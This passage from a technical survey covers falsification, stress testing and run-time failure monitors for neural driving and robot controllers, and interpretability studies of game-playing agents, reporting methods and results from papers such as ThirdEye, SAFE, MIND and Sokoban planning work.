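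Von Stein and Elbaum (2022) applied a falsifier to this network in *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification*. They tested the network alone, without simulating a moving car, so the requirements concerned single outputs. Each stated that a small change to the images must not change a certain output too much. The white-box search used the network's gradients to decide how to alter each pixel, took a small step in that direction, and repeated this up to 100 times before restarting from a new point. They ran it ten times on each of ten images, with up to 100 restarts per run.

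| A small image change must not… | Successful runs | Images with a counterexample, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| change the confidence in the lane lines by more than 10% | 17% | 4 |
| move the far end of a lane line by more than a quarter of a lane | 47% | 6 |
| change the confidence in the positions of cars ahead by more than 10% | 58% | 6 |

Nine of the ten images produced a counterexample to at least one requirement. In one counterexample, the right-hand lane line in the network's output moved 1.118 metres to the right, past the limit of 0.925 metres, and the left-hand line moved 0.302 metres the same way. The output then showed a slight bend in a straight road, although a person could still recognise everything in the picture.

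These percentages measure wrong outputs, not crashes. To push a car out of its lane, the error would probably have to persist over many images, and the rest of openpilot would have to act on it. Random noise of the same size barely changed the output, so ordinary camera noise is unlikely to cause such errors. The result is more worrying if an attacker can control the pixels.

Von Stein and Elbaum's main lesson was that the obstacles can mostly be overcome with engineering effort. The networks previously used to test the falsifier had one input and at most 74 operations, whereas supercombo has four inputs and 356 operations. Adapting the tool took about 80 hours and 300 lines of code, most of which were tests.

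Supercombo is recurrent, so one of its inputs is a memory carried over from earlier images. The tool held this memory fixed while it changed the images, but on a real drive the two depend on each other. A realistic test would vary both together, which the tool could not do.

Related work attacks whole driving systems. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses entries from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of systems that drive in the CARLA simulator.

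### Searching over traffic, obstacles and weather

A closed-loop simulator keeps images and memory consistent, so testers using scenario-based search vary the situation rather than the pixels. A pedestrian-crossing scenario might have five variables: the car's starting speed, the distance at which the pedestrian steps out, the walking speed, the amount of rain and the height of the sun. The simulator runs a drive for each choice of values, and the smallest distance between car and pedestrian can serve as the robustness.

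Some tools fix the whole scene before the run, while others change what road users do during it. Elimelech and colleagues describe AV-Fuzzer, a 2020 tool that uses a genetic algorithm to search for a sequence of actions by other road users. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate scenarios, then combines and alters the most promising ones.

Testers still have to write the scenarios and requirements, and two recent projects address this. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a driving benchmark that pairs abstract scenarios with specifications containing several objectives. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses large language models to draft STL formulas, then generates scenarios from them.

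Elimelech and colleagues tested their search on a simulated car that had to follow a winding track without leaving it or hitting any of three round obstacles. The learned controller received an image from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and set the acceleration and steering. It had been trained until its behaviour seemed to stop improving. The falsifier chose where to put the obstacles.

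When three obstacles were placed at random, the car failed after an average of 84 layouts on the shortest track and 240 on the longest, which implies failure rates of roughly 1.2% and 0.4%. Failures were probably rarer on the longest track because the obstacles had more room to spread out.

The new method builds a tree of layouts. Four times out of five it starts from the layout in which the car came closest to failing, and otherwise from the one nearest to a randomly chosen layout. It then moves one or more obstacles and tests the new layout. The car cannot react to a moved obstacle before its sensor detects it, so the method keeps the old run up to that point and simulates only the rest. The table gives averages over 20 searches, where a step is one cycle of the control loop.

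| Search | Short track: layouts | Short track: steps | Long track: layouts | Long track: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 84 | 3,009 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 3,457 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 2,199 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Tree of layouts | 57 | 1,766 | 110 | 7,518 |

On the long track, the tree search needed less than half as many layouts as random placement and about a third as many steps. On the short track, where failures were more common, the genetic algorithm did worse than random placement. As in ARCH-COMP, guided search helped most when violations were rare.

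The experiment tested one controller in a lightweight simulator, and Elimelech and colleagues expect other methods to do better in other scenarios. This setup is also very different from a large network driving from camera images in traffic. The openpilot study tested such a network, but not in closed loop.

### Could the controller have avoided the failure?

A search that controls other road users can easily cause crashes that no driver could prevent. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a very slow car that cuts in just ahead of a fast one. The requirement "do not crash" is then trivial to falsify, and testers learn nothing about the controller from the counterexample.

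Their remedy is to compute a controlled invariant set, which is a set S of safe states that a good enough controller never has to leave. In the notation used earlier for the closed loop:

for every x in S, there is a command u such that f(x, u, w) is in S for every allowed w

If a run starts inside S and still violates the requirement, a better controller could have prevented the violation.

Chou and colleagues used this set to check S-TaLiRo's results on comma.ai's cruise-control code, which was conventional software, not a neural network. S-TaLiRo found a violation of the required gaps in 68 of 100 searches. In 51 of them, the run started inside the set, so the violation was avoidable. The other 17 violations may have been unavoidable. The method would also work for a learned controller, because it does not depend on the controller's type. But it needs fairly simple equations for the plant,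 which rules out most scenarios with camera images and several road users.

A rough check of the dimensions shows that the obstacles in Elimelech and colleagues' course cannot completely block the track. The track is 1.6 units wide, and the car and each obstacle are 0.2 wide. Even if all three obstacles stood in a row across the track, at least one gap would be 0.25 or wider, which is wider than the car. Some gaps may still be too tight for the car to steer into.

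### Searching for likely failures

Ordinary falsification also ignores how probable a counterexample is. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents as a general framework, looks for the most likely path to a failure. The tester assigns probabilities to the disturbances at each step, such as a pedestrian's change of speed or an error in a sensor reading. The search then tries to maximise

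log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(w_T)

over runs that end in failure, where w₁ to w_T are the disturbances. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence if the disturbances are independent.

Suppose each disturbance follows a normal distribution. One crash requires a single disturbance of three standard deviations, and another requires three disturbances of one standard deviation each. The second sequence is about 20 times as likely (e³), so the search ranks it higher. Robustness alone would not distinguish the two if both runs ended with the same margin.

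The search uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances. The adversary gets more reward for likely disturbances and is penalized if the run ends without a failure. The method is black-box, so the system under test can be a neural network or conventional software. Lee demonstrated the method on a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions, and later work applied it to neural controllers that steer a taxiing aircraft.

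In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than Monte Carlo tree search, and did so more efficiently. That version of adaptive stress testing needed access to the simulator's internal state and a separate search for every starting situation. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed both limitations and demonstrated the result on a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road.

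A likely failure can still be unavoidable. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures. Lee's framework can also search for disturbances that make one system fail but not another, which may help because a crash was avoidable if the second system avoids it under the same disturbances.

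Even a likely and avoidable counterexample is only one run, and engineers may struggle to see which of its details matter. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Corso and Kochenderfer therefore describe failures with STL formulas. A formula might require that the pedestrian speed up at some moment in the first two seconds. It covers many runs, and engineers can read it as a description of when the car fails.

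## What can be read from the activations of a running controller?

A controller's activations often show that a run is failing. A run-time monitor reads them while the controller operates and raises an alarm, and newer methods can also identify some of the internal quantities that triggered it. Unlike a falsifier, a monitor only assesses the runs it is given, and some monitors also need recorded failures to learn from. Looking for weaknesses before any failure has occurred is a separate problem.

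### Patterns of active neurons

An early type of monitor compares current activations with stored ones. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes one for image classifiers whose neurons output either zero or a positive number. For each training image that the trained network classifies correctly, the monitor stores a string of ones and zeros showing which neurons in a layer near the output were active. In operation, it looks for a new image's string among those stored for the predicted class. If it finds no match, it warns that the training data do not support the decision.

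Exact matching can give too many warnings, so the monitor can also accept strings within a small Hamming distance (the number of positions where two strings differ) of a stored string. With three neurons and the single stored string 001, a distance of 1 also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

A looser matching rule gives fewer warnings but misses more errors. One network, which read handwritten digits, misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With exact matching, the monitor flagged 7.66% of all images, and the network had misclassified 10.70% of those. When the monitor allowed a distance of 2, it flagged 0.6% of images, and 31.66% of those were errors. Exact matching therefore caught about 69% of the network's errors, and the looser rule caught about 16%.

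A monitor for stop signs did better. At a distance of 3, it flagged 4.58% of traffic sign images, 54.54% of which the network had misclassified. But these tests used stored images, so they do not show whether a warning would come before a failure in closed loop. Researchers have also mined rules over neuron values from TaxiNet, a network that guides taxiing aircraft.

### Predicting when a car will leave the road

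Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, tested a monitor in closed loop, on a network that steers a simulated car from camera images. Their tool computes how strongly each pixel x influences the steering angle f:

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

These derivatives fluctuate sharply, so ThirdEye averages them over 20 copies of the image with random noise added. Stocco and colleagues call the result an attention map. In normal driving, the map mainly highlights the edges of the lane, and before a failure more of the highlighting may fall on the background. The method is white-box because it needs the network's gradients, but unlike the earlier monitor, it does not store activations.

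ThirdEye scores each map by its average intensity, its average change since the previous map, or the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. A large autoencoder error means the map is unlike those from normal driving. The alarm threshold is the value that 5% of scores should exceed in normal driving, so the tool needs no recorded failures.

The test set had 349 failures. About two-thirds came from networks with deliberately introduced faults, such as wrong labels in the training data. The rest came from rain, snow, fog and darkness that were absent from the network's training data. The monitor had to raise an alarm in a one-second window between one and three seconds before the car left the road.

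The version of ThirdEye that scored the change between maps caught 99% of failures, and 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle, a black-box monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images, caught 86%, and 31% of its alarms were correct. The gap was widest for the faulty networks, where ThirdEye caught every failure and SelfOracle caught 74%. A faulty network can leave the road on a sunny day, when the images are ordinary and give an image-only monitor little sign of the failure.

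ThirdEye would be hard to use in a car because more than half of its alarms are false. It also needs 20 gradient calculations for every image. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which uses ThirdEye as a baseline, warns that this overhead makes heatmaps a doubtful choice for monitoring during operation.

### A failure detector for many robot tasks

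A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. One VLA can attempt many tasks, so a monitor that must be trained separately for each task is of limited use. *SAFE* (2025) looks for signs of failure that different tasks share.

The paper starts from a plot of the activations of π0-FAST, a VLA, on ten simulated tabletop tasks. Whatever the task, activations from failing runs gathered in one region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one run, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two and can mislead, so detectors trained on the activations give better evidence.

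SAFE's simplest detector is a small network g that turns the activation vector e at each step into one number. The function σ squashes that number to between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The training runs are labeled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. SAFE uses successful runs to set an alarm threshold that changes over time. A new successful run should cross this threshold with probability at most α, which the user chooses. This guarantee assumes that the new run is like those used to set the threshold, which may not be true on an unfamiliar task.

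The usual measure for such detectors is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still give many false alarms if its threshold is too low.

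Averaged over four combinations of VLA and simulated benchmark, the simple detector's AUROC was 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones. Much of this performance comes from the activations themselves, as a method that only compares each activation with the most similar stored ones scored 0.81 on trained tasks and 0.74 on new ones. Results also varied between VLAs. On new tasks, the simple detector scored 0.73 for OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and 0.85 for a version of π0.

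A running total can only grow, so a long run tends to score higher than a short one. Failed runs are often long because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Run length may therefore explain part of a high AUROC, unless the comparison controls for it.

### Measuring progress instead of failure

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use duration openly, and they need no failures for training. They fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, to predict the share of the run still to come. In a successful run of length T, this share at time t is 1 − t/T, so the labels cost nothing. During operation, the monitor compares the probe's estimate r(t) with the share that would remain in a successful run of average length μ:

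s(t) = r(t) − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose successful runs take 200 steps on average. At step 100, half the run should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.8, the score is 0.3, so the robot is well behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold and ignores runs that are ahead of schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, a newer VLA, half of them failures. When each run was judged by its highest score, the probe had an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.930 for SAFE's simple detector, which had also trained on 300 failures. The probe was worse at detecting whether a run had already failed at a given moment, at 0.788 compared with the detector's 0.894. On new tasks, the two were about equal over whole runs, at 0.900 and 0.896.

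Many of the probe's alarms came late. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful runs triggered a false alarm, the probe had detected 19% of failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end. A robot has to lose time before it falls behind schedule, which may explain some of the delay.

The results on the physical robot are less certain. In 120 runs on six tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 for judging individual moments, the best of the methods they compared. However, the six task scores they list for the probe average only 0.72. Another monitor, which learns what normal activations look like, has a reported average of 0.69, but its six scores average 0.76, so the probe would not have come first by a plain average. The reported figures may pool the moments from all tasks.

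The probe's worst task was pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Its AUROC there was 0.26, so failed moments usually got lower scores than successful ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill takes up too little of the image to change the activations much. But probes not trained on this task scored 0.84 on it, so the activations must have contained some usable signal. With only ten failures and ten successes per task, chance may also have affected these scores.

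### Rewriting activations as features

An operator cannot tell from a single score what has gone wrong. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the controller may have misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. Individual neurons seldom show which error occurred, because a network represents more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron responds to a mixture of them.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it usually has more internal numbers than its input, but it keeps nearly all of them at zero. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use one in their monitor, MIND. It turns an activation vector x into m feature values and then rebuilds the vector:

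f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

αᵢ(x) = γᵢ fᵢ(x)

x̂ = b′ + α₁(x)u₁ + α₂(x)u₂ + … + α_m(x)u_m

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches most features off. Each feature i has a direction uᵢ of length one and a scale γᵢ, and αᵢ(x) gives its strength. Training chooses the weights, scales and directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α_m(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the activation exactly with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third rebuilds it alone with strength 2, so its penalty is smaller. If a single quantity often pushes the activations in that third direction, the feature should come to represent that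 quantity.

### Do the features describe skills or single episodes?

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that most sparse autoencoder features belong to particular training episodes or scenes. They examined OpenVLA and versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. They could interpret 95 of the 120 features they sampled by hand, but an interpretable feature may mark only one scene in one office.

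To sort thousands of features automatically, Swann and colleagues fitted a classifier to 30 features that they had labelled by hand as general or memorised. For LIBERO it gives

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

Here o is the average number of times the feature switches on in runs where it is active, c is the share of runs where it is active, a is its average peak strength, and r is the average length of an active spell as a share of the run.

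| Controller and training data | Features in one layer | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 1,775 | 8 | 99.5% |

The classifier is strict about which features count as general, and can label a feature memorised even if it is active in every run. For example, a hypothetical feature that switches on exactly once per run, for a tenth of the run, with a peak strength of 0.5, has a 43% probability of being general under the formula, so it counts as memorised. If it switched on twice per run, the probability would be 83%. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features active only at the start or end of runs do not fit their two categories. They put more weight on the comparison between datasets, in which more varied training data was associated with more general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026)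 has since used the same four statistics, with three others, to classify features across a wider set of robot models.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features comes partly from the method used to find them. A VLA processes each camera image as hundreds of patches, alongside the words of the instruction and, in some models, parts of the coming action. Each of these items is called a token and has its own activation vector. Swann and colleagues averaged the vectors at each step into one before fitting the autoencoder, and a person then named each feature by looking at the episodes where it was active. MIND fits the autoencoder to every token separately and names features by a fixed rule.

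The rule starts from a list of concepts written in advance. Some concern the state of the task, such as "the bowl is grasped", and others the coming action, such as "the gripper closes next". The simulator records when each one is true. For each feature and concept, MIND computes two shares:

precision = share of the feature's firings at which the concept is true

recall = share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature fires

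A feature fires when its strength exceeds a set fraction of its maximum, which can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A concept qualifies as the feature's name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. For example, suppose a feature fires 200 times, and the gripper is about to close 186 of those times. Precision is 186/200, or 0.93. If the gripper is about to close 1,000 times in all, recall is 186/1,000, or 0.186, so "gripper about to close" qualifies as a name.

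The name must then pass the same test on new runs, with the firings coming from at least five runs and no run supplying more than half of them. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues chose names on nine tasks at 12 starting positions each, then tested them at eight other positions and on a tenth task. Under the same rule, no name lasted for individual neurons, random directions or the features of an untrained copy of the network.

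These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Swann and colleagues. Between 28 and 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features kept their names at new starting positions, depending on the set of tasks. That is at most 0.4%, about the share that Swann and colleagues classed as general in OpenVLA. The other features may still be general, because a feature gets no name if its meaning is not on the list. Names were more common in π0.5, where the monitor used 4,425 named features from several layers. These features covered only 31 concepts, so many shared a name.

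### Does the controller act through the feature?

A feature can be active whenever the arm is about to move left without causing the movement. To test whether a feature has a causal role, Ahmed and colleagues clamp it, holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the controller runs in closed loop, and check whether the arm's movement matches the feature's name.

On OpenVLA, clamping the feature worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts. It raised the share of steps that went in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or adding random directions of equal size raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. The effect was weaker for the other two concepts, which both concerned moving down.

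On π0.5, the clamp moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features gave 48%. Probes trained with labels to predict the same movement also pointed the wrong way, so the problem is not limited to the autoencoder. A direction that predicts an action well may not reliably indicate what causes it.

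Swann and colleagues could steer π0.5 through some single features but not others. Strengthening a feature linked to lining up with an object made the robot hover above the object instead of picking it up. Strengthening another, linked to carrying, sent the arm straight to the destination with nothing in its grip. But many features with an equally clear meaning had little effect or an unpredictable one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports steering OpenVLA and π0 through internal directions for speed and movement, including on a physical arm.

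A monitor can raise an alarm using a feature that only correlates with failure, but explaining why the controller failed requires a causal link between the feature and the failure.

### An alarm that splits into named parts

MIND keeps five numbers for each named feature. One records whether the feature is on at the current step. Three are the shares of the last 4, 16 and 64 steps during which it was on, and the fifth is how often it has recently switched on or off. Together these numbers form a vector z, and the alarm score is a weighted sum:

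s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₀

Ahmed and colleagues fit the weights to distinguish steps in successful runs from steps in failed runs that came after the failure began. They date the start of a failure to the last time the robot dropped the object, or to the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached, whichever came first. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful training runs would cause a false alarm, and the score must stay above it for three steps in a row to raise an alarm.

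Because the score is a sum, one can compare it exactly, term by term, with the average score s̄ of successful runs:

s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

A concept's contribution is the sum of the terms for all features with that name. In one OpenVLA run, the robot had to put a black bowl on a plate, and the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. Features for closing the gripper contributed 30% of the rise in the score, and features for moving forward contributed 13%. Another 32% came from features that were inactive, though they are active in every ordinary step. No feature for a grasped bowl had become active. This suggests that the gripper closed too early.

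The arithmetic explains the alarm exactly, but the failure may have another cause. If two features are usually active together, the fitting procedure can give the weight to either. Ahmed and colleagues checked for this by refitting the monitor on resampled runs. For the median alarm, the leading concept stayed among the top three in 90 to 95% of refits.

### How well did MIND detect failures?

The table compares MIND with a monitor that uses the full activation vector. It gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of successful runs with a false alarm. LingBot-VLA is a third controller.

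| Controller and task | Full activation | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, robot with pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
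| π0.5, robot with cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

In simulation, MIND loses little by using only named features. On π0.5, its AUROC was 0.991 and the comparison method's was 0.988, a difference too small to be meaningful with 77 failures and 88 successes. MIND raised false alarms on three successful runs (3%) and the comparison method on five (6%), a gap of only two runs. MIND also caught 99% of the failures, compared with 95%, and typically did so 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25.

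The π0.5 result, MIND's best detection score, came from a monitor based on decision trees rather than the weighted sum, so the exact split into named parts does not apply to it. The weighted-sum version gives the cleanest explanation but has a lower detection score.

Run duration does not explain the good results. Ahmed and colleagues tried a simple rule that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. On π0.5, the alarm typically came 158 steps after the failure began. For LingBot-VLA, they scored only the opening steps, where duration cannot distinguish failures from successes, and both monitors did much worse. Most pot-lifting failures happened after those steps, so the monitors had little to detect.

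On the physical robot, neither main monitor was distinguishable from chance. For the pot and lid, MIND's AUROC was 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.95. An alternative version that averaged three kinds of monitor reached 0.84 (0.64 to 1.00). It caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in eight successes. Ahmed and colleagues had specified this version before fitting, but it was the best of several, so its score is probably somewhat inflated.

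They attribute the weak robot results to short recordings. The operator stopped the arm about two seconds after a run went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the steps in failed runs showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. The small number of runs seems to matter less. When they cut the OpenVLA data to as many runs as the robot had, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00.

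### How good are the explanations?

After an alarm, MIND passes its record of named features to a language model, which writes a short note. The notes mostly agreed with the record, and on OpenVLA 85 to 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and motion matched it. But when checked against the simulator, the notes named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A mechanical rule applied to the same record was right in 16.

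The language model was given the rule's answer in its prompt and kept that answer in 41 of the 48 cases, so it is probably not the main problem. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the list of concepts does not cover the stages of a task well enough to separate the types of failure.

The naming rule may add to the difficulty. It requires high precision but allows recall as low as 5%, so a feature can be named "bowl grasped" even if it stays off during most grasps. When the feature is on, the bowl is very likely in the gripper, but its being off is only weak evidence that the bowl has not been grasped. Several features with the same name may together cover more of the grasps. Even so, notes that rely on a feature never having come on are less reliable than notes that rely on one that did.

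### Where do the training failures come from?

SAFE and MIND are trained on failures as well as successes, and failures are harder to collect from a good controller. π0.5 rarely failed the chosen LIBERO tasks, so Ahmed and colleagues moved objects by up to 13 centimetres and rotated them by up to 45 degrees, which made 30% of the attempts fail. A falsifier could search for such arrangements more systematically.

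The choice of failures affects what the monitor can detect. In the cup task, the robot had to stack two cups inside a third. The best monitor raised an alarm for all six failures on the second cup but missed all four on the first, where the runs stopped before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

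## Can inspection predict a failure that no test has produced?

There is little evidence so far that inspection can predict an unknown failure. In most of the cases below, researchers either knew about the failure before they looked inside the network or caused it themselves by altering the network. In a clear success, someone would see something in the network, infer from it a particular failure that has not occurred in any run, and then produce that failure in a run.

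Much of the detailed work uses networks that play simple games. These networks act in closed loop, though they don't control physical machines. Researchers can easily generate thousands of new levels to check a prediction.

### Misread objects in a platform game

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network that plays the game from 64-by-64-pixel images. The network outputs the next action and a value, which estimates the chance of finishing the level.

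They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output. In its simplest form, the contribution of an activation aᵢ to the value V is

aᵢ × ∂V/∂aᵢ

Hilton and colleagues combined the channels of one hidden layer into a few features, some of which responded mainly to one kind of object, such as coins or buzzsaws. They could then see which objects raised or lowered the value at each moment.

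Hilton and colleagues chose which moments to inspect by searching recorded runs for steps where the outcome differed sharply from the network's estimate. Inspecting those moments exposed two misread objects. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. Each error lasted a single time step and did not affect the agent's actions, so no failure followed.

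The network failed on about one level in 200, and attribution usually helped explain the failures examined. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the network, which has no memory, steered the agent into the saw. But attribution was used to explain these failures only after they had occurred.

To test their interpretation of the features, they edited the weights by hand to make the network blind to one kind of object. If a feature really detects buzzsaws, removing its influence should increase collisions with buzzsaws and have little other effect. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

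| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The predicted failures appeared, and the first edit caused almost no others. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction. However, the first edit caused only about 40% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

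Hilton and colleagues also trained networks on only 100 levels. In one network, the value rose smoothly through each level and depended on irrelevant background objects, which suggested that the network had memorised how long each level takes. Such a network should do badly on new levels. The two networks trained this way completed only 62% and 64% of new levels, compared with nearly 100% of their training levels. This prediction was correct but easy to make, because the researchers had deliberately restricted the training levels and similar overfitting was already known from other games.

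### A failure that attribution missed

The CoinRun network that Hilton and colleagues had examined also had a much larger flaw. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin elsewhere, their own agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. Hilton and colleagues' network did the same.

Attribution had shown that the coin raised the value, and on the original levels it probably did. But the coin and the end of the level always appeared together there, so nobody could tell from this result which one the agent would pursue if they were separated. On the changed levels, the coin generally stopped contributing to the value. In hindsight, the misread background shape may have been a clue, because it was next to a wall and perhaps the network recognised coins partly by their surroundings. Nobody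 drew that conclusion before the coin was moved.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, chose a network because it was already known to fail in this way. It had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

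About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with activations from other mazes. At the point where the two routes divide, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

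These channels would not have revealed the failure to someone who didn't know about it, because they record where the cheese is, and the agent may still go to the corner. The reported forecast of the agent's choice used three distances measured in the maze rather than anything inside the network. It was 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese.

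### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Later work on the puzzle game Sokoban gives a more complete account of how a network chooses its actions. The agent must push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if any. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Across the whole board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent has moved.

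To check that the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's own direction w for a chosen prediction to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + w

In the last layer, directions from trained probes made the agent take the long route itself in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for directions from untrained probes. They made it push the box along the long route in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1%. An observer could therefore see a bad plan several steps before the agent carries it out, but only for the level being played.

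Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out from the weights how a similar network builds its plans. Certain channels mark which way a box will leave each square. The weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If two routes compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

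This mechanism implies that the network should take whichever route is completed first, even if it is longer. Normally the shorter route is completed first, so this behavior doesn't show. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes into the network's memory at the start of a level, one 13 steps long and the other seven, each missing two squares. The network took the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network took the shorter one.

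Of these cases, this one comes closest to a successful prediction, because the researchers inferred the poor choice from the mechanism before they produced it. But they produced it in one specially built level, and they had to write to the network's memory to do it. The experiment does not show that the agent would make the same mistake in ordinary play.

Earlier tests had already found the agent's more serious failures. It had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares and could solve a zigzag level up to 15 by 15 but no larger. Inspection showed that it failed on larger boards because the activations that mark a route fade as the route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve the zigzag up to 25 by 25. Someone who had noticed the fading on small boards could have predicted the failure on large ones without those tests.

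### A robot arm that returns to old positions

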